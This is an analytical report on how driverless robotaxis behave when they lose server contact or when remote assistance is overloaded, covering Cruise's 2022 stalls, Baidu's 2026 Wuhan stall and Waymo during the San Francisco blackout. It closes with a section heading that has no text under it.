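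A vehicle and its fleet server usually detect a lost link with a periodic signal called a heartbeat. Each sends the other a tiny message at a fixed interval, such as every half second, and runs a timer that restarts whenever a message arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, that side treats the link as lost. At that interval, a five-second limit means ten messages in a row have to go missing.

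A remotely driven car must start its fallback well under a second after losing its connection, because nobody is steering once the commands stop. A car that drives itself can wait much longer, and usually should. At 40 mph, it takes 28 seconds to drive through a 500-meter tunnel with no signal. With a five-second limit, the car would start looking for a place to stop inside the tunnel, while with a 60-second limit it would come out the other end and reconnect. If each of 1,000 cars in a fleet drives through ten such tunnels a day, a five-second limit causes 10,000 needless fallbacks a day.

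With a long limit, a car may drive for longer without a connection. During that time, a rider who presses the help button gets no answer, and the car receives no updates about new road closures. These problems seem less serious than having the car pull over in every tunnel.

The vehicle should also try to work out what has failed. Its modem can detect whether there is a signal from a tower. If there isn't, the vehicle is probably in a coverage gap, and driving on is likely to restore the connection. If there is a signal and other internet addresses respond but the fleet server doesn't, the fault is probably at the company's end, so the vehicle could drive across the whole city without reconnecting.

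A server may keep sending heartbeats even after the program that passes requests to staff has crashed. The car then appears to be connected and waits for an answer that will never come. To avoid this, the program that passes on requests has to send the heartbeats itself, and every confirmation request needs its own time limit.

### Continuing, pulling over or stopping in the lane

Once the limit has passed, the car can continue its trip, pull over or stop in its lane. A sensibly designed car first checks its sensors, computers, steering and brakes. If they all work, it can keep going until it reaches a parking space, a wide shoulder or a quiet side street, because losing the connection hasn't made the road any harder to drive. On an elevated highway with no shoulder, the nearest good place may be beyond the next exit. If that exit is 2 kilometers away, the car drives normally in traffic for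 about 90 seconds at 50 mph to reach it.

Stopping in the lane makes sense when the car can't trust its sensors or can't steer. It may also be the only choice if the car was already stuck and waiting for advice when the link failed. Even then, a good system would keep looking for a way out, such as backing up a few meters or turning into a side street.

A car that is otherwise working might still stop in its lane after losing the connection, for several reasons. Its designers may have decided that it should never move without supervision. The software that pulls the car over may need data from the server, such as a list of permitted stopping places. Or a bug may cause an onboard program to freeze while it waits for a reply.

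Before a car resumes its trip, the link should be stable for a while, or a car at the edge of coverage will keep stopping and starting. The car should discard old messages, such as an approval sent four minutes ago, because the street has changed since then. The company must also decide whether the car may set off by itself or needs a person to release it. Automatic release is faster, but risky if the car also stopped for a second reason that it failed to recognize. Release by a person is more cautious, but after a fleet stall, staff must approve each stopped car separately when they are busiest.

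### What Waymo, Nuro and Aurora promise

In the 2026 letters to Senator Markey, Waymo gave the most specific description of what happens when its cars lose contact with remote assistance. It wrote that they are "capable of continuing to drive safely to find an appropriate place to pull over," which is a slightly weaker claim than saying they will do so. Waymo doesn't say how far a car would drive or what it would do if it couldn't find a place to pull over. It treats its fallback protocols as confidential.

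Nuro wrote in a letter that its vehicle automatically comes to a "safe state" if it loses all connectivity. The letter doesn't define the term, which could cover both parking at the curb and stopping in a traffic lane. It also doesn't describe what happens when the connection is too weak to be useful but hasn't failed completely, as can happen in a crowd.

Aurora promises that a truck that gets no answer will make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. This also covers a lost connection, because no answer can reach the truck without a connection. Interiano also says Aurora's internal policies include plans to keep operating through network disruptions. The company therefore seems to expect its trucks to drive through some outages and pull over in others. Pulling over is easier for trucks on freeways because most American freeways have shoulders, unlike most city streets.

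Motional and Zoox also describe fallbacks that work without a connection. Markey asked for the companies' fallback plans, but none of the seven letters explains how a vehicle detects that it has lost contact, how long it waits or what it needs before it can move again. Without those details, the promises are hard to compare. One company's car might react after five seconds and another's after five minutes, and both companies could truthfully say that their cars pull over.

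### Cruise loses contact with its cars

Around midnight on June 28, 2022, Calvin Hu pulled up at an intersection near Golden Gate Park in San Francisco, behind two of Cruise's driverless Chevrolet Bolts. A third was in the next lane. When the light turned green, none of them moved. Hu estimated that they blocked the road for at least 15 minutes. A paratransit bus, which carries people with disabilities, was also stuck between stopped Cruise cars, according to SFist's *GM Cruise Robotaxis Froze and Blocked SF Streets* (2022).

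WIRED's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) cites internal messages showing that nearly 60 vehicles became disabled over 90 minutes after they all lost contact with a Cruise server. As many as 20 of them blocked traffic downtown, and some stopped in crosswalks.

Some of the 60 cars may have stood still for only part of the 90 minutes. But an eyewitness told the San Francisco Examiner that up to 20 cars stood at the corner of Gough and Fulton streets for about two hours, according to a summary in the AI Incident Database. Data Center Dynamics' *Server outage causes Cruise self-driving cars to block traffic* reports that people had to retrieve each car by hand. If so, the cars either could not drive themselves away or were not allowed to.

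Cruise had already lost touch with its entire fleet for 20 minutes on May 18, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise Server Crash Causes Self-Driving Car Blockades On San Francisco Streets*. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, counts at least four losses of server contact between May and the story's publication in July. An anonymous employee had also written to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that Cruise lost contact with its driverless vehicles "with regularity".

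The 2022 stalls are strong evidence that Cruise's cars depended on a server at the time. Hu's intersection had a working traffic light and an open road beyond it, so nothing there required human advice, yet the cars stopped without clearing the intersection. The internal messages link the stoppage to the server, and no other cause easily explains why so many cars stopped on the same night. The messages don't show whether Cruise designed the cars to stop when contact failed or the software did so by accident.

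In August 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon and colleagues, citing a city filing, describe them as clustered in the travel lanes of narrow streets and unable to clear the road. Cruise reportedly said festival crowds had overloaded the wireless service. The paper's summary doesn't mention a cause, so that explanation comes only from the company.

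Congestion is a plausible explanation but a weak excuse, because companies know festival dates months in advance. They could keep cars away from crowded areas, or at least give them a fallback that doesn't need bandwidth. When coverage is poor for a few hours, companies should offer fewer rides rather than let their cars block a neighborhood.

### One hundred cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had its largest fleet in Wuhan, with more than 1,000 cars (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police there began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters that 100 or more cars were involved (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan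 caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026).

Witnesses saw cars stopped in fast lanes and in the middle of elevated roads, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Their hazard lights were flashing, so at least some of their software was still running. Videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

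*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed an active trip, and customer service didn't answer. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was rushing past. His journey, normally about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

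Other riders got very different results from the emergency button. One reached customer service within seconds and left the car. Another told reporters that the system kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 calls to get through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A student took 30 minutes to reach anyone, and the promised help never came, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

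Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the stall. China also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for a time (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). In June, residents found rows of the cars under sunshades in a parking lot (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). Riders could hail cars again in three outer districts from early August. In November, local authorities described the work in one of those districts as road testing to prepare for a phased return of commercial service, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？*).

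### Three explanations for the Wuhan stall

The police said in their first statement that a "system failure" had probably caused the stall and that the investigation was continuing. A "system failure" could be a fault in the cars, the fleet server or the connection between them.

金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes an account of the rider who got through to customer service quickly. The car's screen first showed a message about a driving system malfunction, with staff due in five minutes. Ten minutes later, nobody had come, and an agent on the emergency line told the rider that it was a network fault. The agent may have known little about the cause, so the statement isn't strong evidence.

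People in the industry offered a third explanation. One told the Shanghai news outlet The Paper that the cars had probably encountered something unexpected that triggered a safety self-check, a deliberate protective response. The Paper did not identify this person as a Baidu employee, and they were apparently making an informed guess. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and that this triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping in place, but it gives no source.

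All three accounts could be true at once. A fault in a fleet server would be a system failure, the cars would register it as a network problem, and a built-in rule could then make them stop. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thought a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at the same time.

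Simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause, which could still be the driving software. All the cars presumably run nearly the same software, so a faulty update could stop many of them together. The rider said the car had been jerky from the start of the trip, before it turned a corner and stopped, which fits a software fault slightly better than a lost connection. But one jerky ride is weak evidence, and an unstable connection might also have made the car jerky if the software was waiting for replies.

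A general mobile network outage is an unlikely cause. Passengers called the police and customer service from inside the stopped cars and posted videos online, so the public network was working at least in part. The fault was more probably in Baidu's servers or in something specific to the cars' connection, such as the carrier equipment that handles their subscriptions.

Lu's car is the best clue to whether the cars could still drive. It left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded. If his account is right, the car was physically able to move out of the way for most of the time it stood there, and something other than its steering or motor held it back, perhaps a missing approval from the company. This is one passenger's experience, and the other cars may have had different problems.

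Eight months after the stall, neither the city nor Baidu appears to have published an explanation. The city's transport bureau said on April 2 that it was investigating and would publish the results. In early September, 金融科技日报 reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs. At the end of November, 虎嗅网's review of the Wuhan business referred only to an "abnormal" stoppage and gave no cause.

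The missing explanation matters because each possible cause needs a different fix. If the cars stopped because of a rule, Baidu has to change the rule so that a working car pulls off the road before stopping. If a program froze while waiting for the server, engineers have to find every place where the driving software waits for a server. If a faulty update caused the stop, the company should send updates to a few cars at a time. Without an explanation, other companies can't tell which of these mistakes to look for in their own systems.

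Baidu's cars that returned to service in Guangdong province in June had a new safety card showing the emergency release handle and the escape hammer, according to 王. The card can help riders who can't open the door, but in Wuhan the doors did open, and passengers stayed inside because they were surrounded by moving traffic.

### When the stop is the hazard

Tandon and colleagues argue that stopping reduces risk only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary car. The incidents they collected show several ways this can fail.

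Drivers behind a stopped car may not have enough time to react. On a highway, a driver traveling at 80 km/h (50 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 3.4 meters per second squared needs about 106 meters to stop. Flashing hazard lights help only if the driver can see them from that far away. If a truck blocks the view and swerves at the last moment, the driver behind it may have less than half that distance. Stopping in the fast lane of a ring road therefore loses much of the safety that stopping was supposed to provide. Pulling over also carries some risk because the car has to change lanes, but only for seconds, while some of the Wuhan cars stood in traffic for an hour or more.

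San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in front of light rail trains and streetcars, which can't steer around a car on their tracks. A bus may be able to pass a stopped car on a wide avenue, but not on the narrow streets of North Beach. Even a short delay to an ambulance or fire engine can be fatal.

A car that pulls over can still block traffic if it stops in the wrong place. During severe weather in Austin, several driverless cars pulled over as designed, but some stopped in places that partly blocked traffic, including one by a ramp, and police officers had to move cars. To avoid such mistakes, a system has to check that other vehicles can still get past, as well as find the nearest gap at the side of the road.

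In rare cases, moving is worse than staying put. In October 2023, a Cruise car stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Tandon and colleagues present this as a case in which a sudden stop made things worse, but the attempt to pull over caused the dragging. A rule that a car must always leave the lane would therefore be as dangerous as a rule that it must always stop at once, so the car has to identify what it has hit before it moves.

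Tandon and colleagues recommend that disabled cars move to a safe area before they stop and that people have more influence over what the cars do. Part of that proposal relies on remote guidance and remote driving, which need the connection that has failed.

Their other suggestions could work without a connection. A police officer could wave a stopped car to the curb if its onboard software recognized the gesture. In one experiment they cite, software recognized traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. The experiment used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, and darkness, rain or a crowd would make the task harder. Software that follows spoken instructions such as "pull over at the curb" might also help, though people without any authority could give them too. Neither method is much use in the middle of an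 elevated highway, where nobody should have to walk into fast traffic to direct a car.

### How well the promise to pull over has held up

In public accounts of these stalls, cars often didn't pull over. People in both cities photographed or described cars stopped in travel lanes, at intersections and in crosswalks, and many stayed there long enough to cause jams. Driverless cars in general therefore can't be assumed to clear the road after losing contact.

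The record is much less useful for estimating how often vehicles fail. Reports may cover most of the bad stops and almost none of the good ones, because a robotaxi that loses its link and parks on a side street doesn't prompt a call to the police. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, and the traffic officer counted at least 100 that had stalled. The rest may have been charging, kept their connection or pulled over without anyone noticing. The same uncertainty applies to Cruise's smaller failures in 2022.

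The stalls also involved Cruise and Baidu, neither of which made promises to Markey. Waymo's cars blocked streets during the 2025 blackout in San Francisco, but a surge in confirmation requests contributed to the blockages, so the blackout doesn't clearly show how the cars behave when they lose their connection. No comparable public test exists for Nuro's cars or Aurora's trucks. So far, the companies' promises only describe how the vehicles are designed to behave, though they may well be true. Waymo's cars in particular should be able to do what the company promised, since they already pull over to drop off passengers many thousands of times a day.

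A regulator could test the promise fairly cheaply by having a company disconnect a few test cars at places the regulator chooses, such as a narrow street, a tunnel, an elevated highway and a busy intersection. Observers would record how long each car kept driving, where it stopped, whether traffic could get past and what it needed to move again. The company should also switch off the fleet server while leaving the mobile connection working, because a car that handles a tunnel well may still freeze when it has a strong signal but the server doesn't respond. A server failure seems closer to what happened to Cruise in June 2022, and possibly to Baidu in Wuhan.

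## What happens when many vehicles need help at once: the San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars began to stop at intersections where the traffic signals were out. The cars were still sending requests to Waymo's staff during the blackout, unlike Cruise's cars, which had stalled in 2022 because they lost contact with a server. Waymo said the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some outside experts suspected that the mobile network had failed as well.

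### From the substation fire to the suspension of service

Small outages began at about 9:40 that morning, according to CBS News. The main failure came at 1:04 p.m. The power company, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent's *SF X (Mission) Substation Outage Event* (2026) traces the fire to an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, in a switch cabinet. More than 120,000 customers lost power. The outage peaked at about 4 p.m., when PG&E shut down equipment to protect firefighters, according to KTVU's *San Francisco power outage*.

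Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours, they crossed dark traffic signals without notable trouble. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because some of its buildings had lost power.

Confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for answers. The surge came just after sunset, and darkness may have contributed because unlit signals are harder to see at night. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and hurried to park its cars or bring them in. It announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. (Mission Local, 2025) and resumed service the next day.

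The first hours were slightly less smooth than the filing suggests. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) dates the first complaint about a stalled Waymo to about the same time, at an intersection where the traffic light was out. These were isolated cases, and neither shows that the staff were already overloaded.

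Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the stall an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't deal with so many cars needing help at once. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). It is unclear whether he called before 5:55 p.m.

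An earlier suspension would have helped, but less than one might expect, because a car that stops taking rides still has to drive to a parking space or a depot. It often passes through more dark intersections on the way and may send a new request for help at each one. The city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo was also short of places to send its cars because some of its facilities had lost power. The best time to bring the cars in was probably between 3 and 5 p.m., when they were still crossing dark signals without much help.

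### 829 cars and 1,593 stops

California's regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a driverless car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo's cars had 1,593 stoppage events in the outage area that day, an average of 1.9 per car.

Several accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority repeats that figure in its summary of a city hearing. A New York Times article, republished by The Star as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, says the outage left nearly 1,600 Waymos frozen. At most 829 cars can have stalled, because there were no more than that in the area. Waymo has not published how many cars stalled at least once, or the most that were stalled at one time.

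The number of stops is only a rough measure of the disruption. Waymo notes that it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or waiting behind another stationary vehicle. But it also counts a three-minute stop the same as a fifty-minute one. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours stationary, and the true total must be higher.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on, "fully autonomously" in Waymo's words. That figure includes any stop where a remote agent confirmed that a signal was dark and the car then crossed, because the automated driving system did the driving. Waymo adds that it can't always tell whether a car needed the agent's help without an expert review of that stop. The figure is good evidence that few cars needed someone to come and fetch them, but it doesn't show whether they could have managed without remote staff.

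For the remaining stops, a person moved the car. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. Some of these cars had already parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo and the city disagree about how often police officers and firefighters had to move stuck cars. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved. The city's transport agency, in its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), counts at least four incidents in which first responders documented moving stuck driverless cars. It thinks the true number is probably higher because crews had more urgent work than keeping records. The two counts may not cover the same things, since Waymo's includes only cars whose driving system a first responder disengaged, while the city's may include cars moved in other ways and doesn't name the company in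 all four cases. The city's figure seems the better guide to the burden on its crews, since they would know about cases Waymo never heard about.

### An ambulance, two fires and a hotline

At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th streets and encountered a disabled Waymo car. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, the second time to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. The records don't include the patient's condition or the effect of the delay.

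Firefighters went to a fire in Chinatown at 5:32 p.m. The first unit was there within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked Grant Avenue and delayed another unit. The city had already messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called the hotline at 5:43 was still on hold ten minutes later. At the substation that afternoon, firefighters had to move a car themselves to make room for the units behind them.

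Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day, though SFMTA says most of these were unrelated to driverless cars.

The hotline had already failed on a much smaller scale on June 8, 2025. Dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from the mayor. This earlier failure makes it harder to blame December's long hold times entirely on an unprecedented blackout.

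The city identified 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stuck Waymo blocked a public transit vehicle, and one of those vehicles lost 41 minutes. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one driverless car. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who lives in San Francisco, told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that drivers would go around one stalled car, but a few together look dangerous.

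Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Smith points out that freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case. If three cars are stuck in a row and an agent responds to the last one first, that car still can't move until the two in front do.

### A queue of questions or a failing network

Waymo gave its main explanation three days after the blackout in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, and a backlog built up.

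Jack Stoddard, a lawyer for Waymo, gave the same account at a California Public Utilities Commission hearing on January 9 (*Prehearing Conference*, 2026). He said Waymo had deliberately biased its cars toward requesting confirmation during early deployment. The approach had worked in smaller outages. The company was now changing the software so that the cars would rely less on getting an answer.

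According to the January 30 filing, cars that are uncertain about a dark signal wait until a remote agent has dealt with their request. In normal service, Waymo's cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies, so a slow answer has little effect. At a dark intersection, they apparently had to wait for the answer, so any delay by the staff kept them waiting longer in the street.

The explanation involving the mobile network also comes partly from Waymo. On the Monday after the blackout, a spokesperson wrote to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell that the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. The blog post a day later did not mention connectivity. For *Here's Why Waymo's Robotaxis Freaked Out During The San Francisco Outage*, Dnistran (2025) asked the company whether slow mobile data had played a part, and reported no reply.

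Other accounts suggest that the mobile network was weak. Axios reported that the outage knocked out cellular service as well as traffic signals, and experts it interviewed suspected that the cars had lost contact with remote staff. An anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, who carried phones on three carriers, described almost no service on any of them in parts of the blackout area. A single unverified comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with backup batteries at cell towers running down. By 5 p.m., the main outage had lasted four hours, long enough to exhaust the batteries at some sites.

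Connectivity does not come up in the filing or in the discussion of the outage at the January hearing. The judge had asked Waymo to explain why its cars stopped, so the company had an obvious chance to raise it, and blaming the carriers might have been convenient. But a company that tells regulators its cars drive themselves may not want to discuss what they lose when the signal is bad. The omission is some evidence against a large network failure, but it doesn't outweigh the spokesperson's statement.

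Two other facts suggest that the delays came from a queue for human help rather than from lost connections. Waymo received far more requests than usual, and a car with no connection can't send one, so many of the cars must have been able to get at least a short message through. The dispatchers' phone calls also reached Waymo but were left on hold, which suggests that too few people were available to answer them. At a later hearing, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests.

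But a weak connection could have made the queue worse. An agent needs a clear, recent view of the intersection before confirming that it is safe to cross. If the video arrives late or keeps freezing, each answer takes longer, and the cars further back in the queue wait longer too. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Waymo's statements over those few days fit a mixture of both.

Soon after the blackout, Smith raised two more possibilities. The cars may have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo may have managed the queue badly, for instance by not putting the most urgent requests first. No public evidence supports the first possibility. The second seems more plausible, since Waymo later said it had created a system for setting priorities.

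### How slower answers produce a traffic jam

A simple calculation shows how sensitive such a system is. Suppose that all 829 cars are driving in the blackout area at once, that each reaches a dark signal every three minutes of driving, and that 40 percent of these encounters prompt a request for help. Each car then drives an average of 7.5 minutes between requests. Seventy agents answer the requests, and a waiting car stands still and makes no further requests. Apart from the 829 cars and the 70 agents, these numbers are assumptions.

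If each answer takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle 140 requests a minute. The cars send about 104, so roughly a quarter of the agents are free at any moment and requests rarely have to wait.

If each answer takes 60 seconds, the agents can handle only 70 requests a minute. The cars would send more than that, so a queue forms. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off when the cars still driving send 70 requests a minute. At that rate, serving all 829 cars once takes 829 ÷ 70, or 11.8 minutes. A car spends 7.5 of those minutes driving, so the average delay is the other 4.3 minutes, including the minute it takes to answer.

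The same steps give the results for other answer times.

| Time per answer | Requests the agents can answer per minute | Average delay per request | Cars standing still at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 140 | 0.5 minutes | 52 |
| 45 seconds | 93 | 1.4 minutes | 129 |
| 60 seconds | 70 | 4.3 minutes | 304 |
| 90 seconds | 47 | 10.3 minutes | 479 |

The staff can keep up as long as each answer takes less than about 41 seconds. Beyond that, each extra second adds much more than a second to the delay. Doubling the answer time from 30 to 60 seconds makes the delay almost nine times as long, and the average wait is then long enough to count as a stoppage event. A company that tracked only its average answer time on quiet days would have little warning of these delays.

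The real inputs were probably different. The 829 cars operated in the area at some point during an 11-hour period, so 829 is an upper limit on how many were there at once. If there were 500 cars and each answer took one minute, the 70 agents would keep up. But 70 is Waymo's February 2026 figure for its whole fleet, and some of those agents have other jobs or lack the right certification. If only 35 agents were available for San Francisco, 30-second answers would produce the same 4.3-minute delay as one-minute answers from all 70.

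In the example, cars also meet dark signals much more often than Waymo's figures suggest. With one-minute answers, they would cross 7,000 dark signals in 40 minutes, while the real cars crossed slightly more than that in the whole day. Spread over the five hours from 1 to 6 p.m., 7,000 crossings come to about 23 a minute. If 40 percent of them prompted a request, and each request took an agent one minute, there would be about nine requests a minute, enough to keep only nine of 70 agents busy.

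An average day's worth of dark signals therefore can't explain the backlog. The requests may have come within a short period, as Waymo's phrase "concentrated spike" suggests. The cars may have sent several requests about the same intersection, or many other requests as traffic jammed around them. Few agents may have been free, or each answer may have taken several minutes because the scenes were confusing or the video was poor. The 7,000 figure also leaves out cars that got stuck and never crossed.

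There is good evidence that a queue formed, but much less about why it got so long. Waymo could largely settle this by publishing, for each five minutes of that afternoon, how many requests arrived, how many agents were working and how long an answer took. If it also had the times when each car sent its request and the server received it, it could separate network delay from staff delay. For now, the most reasonable reading is that the queue got so long mainly because Waymo had too little staff capacity, and that poor connections lengthened it by an unknown amount.

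### Waymo's repairs

Waymo's main fix lets staff mark a region as having no power, so cars that enter it now expect dark traffic signals. Before this change, each car handled each dark signal separately, even when hundreds of others had just encountered the same problem. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" about dark lights, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*.

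By the end of January, the company had also added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. Such an alert might have shortened the delay on December 20, when almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension.

Reducing the number of requests can eliminate the queue. In the example with one-minute answers, if the blackout marker cuts the share of dark signals that prompt a request from 40 to 10 percent, the cars send about 27 requests a minute, well within what 70 agents can handle. Waymo could also eliminate the queue by adding 28 agents, but they would have to be at their desks within minutes of the surge, while a software change covers the whole fleet.

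The drawback is that cars cross more dark intersections without confirmation from a remote agent. That seems acceptable if the cars recognize dead signals as reliably as Waymo says. Remote agents also make mistakes, as the red-light case in San Francisco showed, and waiting in the middle of a jammed intersection is dangerous too. But Waymo has not published how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a mistake at a dark signal. If that happened more than very rarely, the change has eased a traffic problem but created a safety problem.

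The marker also has to reach the cars over the mobile network. A car that receives it can keep using it if the network later fails, but a car that loses its connection first won't receive it. It would make sense for the onboard software to infer a blackout on its own when the car passes several dark signals in a row and the street lamps are also off. Waymo doesn't say in its filing whether the software does this.

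A bigger limitation is that the repair only addresses dark signals. An earthquake would also bring rubble, crowds and broken roads, and the cars would request remote help with all of them. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the January hearing that the blackout might be a dress rehearsal for something much worse, and doubted that any company could keep enough remote operators ready for a sudden emergency. His members compete with Waymo, but the numbers support his doubt. A more general remedy would be a time limit on waiting, after which a car has to clear the intersection and find a place at the curb. Waymo didn't include such a limit in the fixes it listed in its filing.

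### The March 2026 hearing

At first, Waymo would not disclose how many stops had occurred. Stoddard argued in January that even the number was a trade secret, because a competitor could combine it with a map of the outage to work out how intensively Waymo used its fleet. Waymo voluntarily published the number three weeks later.

On March 2, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Jain and two colleagues. One colleague, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, took responsibility for the communication failures. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," he said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Jain said the requests had built up as the outage continued into the evening, which matches the filing.

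Cooper told the supervisors that Waymo had revised its procedures for power cuts and could bring in more staff during major incidents. The company had also given its hotline staff more training. These are sensible steps, but the supervisors could not get the details they needed to judge whether the steps were enough. Cooper had no figure for the extra staff. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority noted that the company also declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

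The city's emergency and fire departments wanted Waymo to connect its software directly to their "avoid the area" messages, so that cars would stay away from emergency scenes. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. A direct connection would have been useful in Chinatown, where the city sent two such messages and a Waymo car still ended up across the fire crew's route. But it would work only while cars were in contact, so Waymo would also need a rule for cars that lose contact when already inside the area.

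Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during a San Francisco emergency. Jain replied that their location had played no part in the stall. He is probably right about network delay, since an extra fifth of a second per round trip is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes. Staff outside the blackout area also keep their own power. But an agent who knows the city might decide faster whether a dark, crowded intersection is passable, which would shorten the wait for every car behind in the queue.

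At the time of the hearing, a state law was soon to require robotaxi companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds. The city had also asked state regulators in February to require emergency plans. Promises about the hotline will be easier to check than promises about the cars, because dispatchers can time their own calls.

### Gridlock on the Fourth of July

Waymo's next big test in the city came on July 4, 2026, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks. This time the company prepared by sending an employee to the city's emergency operations center and agreeing to limit where people could hail its cars. The city's fire chief, cited in The Star, said Waymo also had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles.

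Reports of stalled Waymos still reached the center more than two hours before the show. Several of the cars ran out of battery, and tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. The city's emergency management department wrote that it took two hours to clear the cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported dozens of stranded cars in the Presidio, a large park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some human drivers were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

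Waymo said its cars were one of several causes of the congestion in the Presidio. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, agrees that the number of private cars was another. He also describes a letter in which Uber blamed Waymo for a few key obstructions. Uber competes with Waymo for riders, which is a reason to treat its letter with some caution.

Neither Waymo nor the city blamed a lost connection in the accounts reported by The Star. A crowd of that size can overload a mobile network, and some cars may have stalled while waiting for advice that came late, but nobody has published evidence that this happened. Once traffic had locked up, the connection hardly mattered, because neither a remote agent nor a person at the wheel can do much to move a car with vehicles on every side.

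The blackout repairs would not have helped either, because the signals were working and the cars had no dead ones to ask about. A Jaguar I-Pace, a common car in Waymo's fleet, has a battery of about 90 kilowatt-hours. If its computers, sensors and heating draw 3 kilowatts while it stands still, three hours in a jam use only about a tenth of that. The cars that ran flat had therefore probably arrived with little charge, which suggests a planning mistake.

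A fleet server could prevent this by sending only well-charged cars toward a large event and calling the others back before the roads fill. It could also limit the number of cars in the area, since robotaxis don't need to stay in a crowd after dropping off their passengers. Both measures need the network only beforehand, while it still works normally. The date and place of the fireworks were public well in advance, so there was more warning than Waymo had of the substation fire.

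## Whether a vehicle without any link could still drive to a destination

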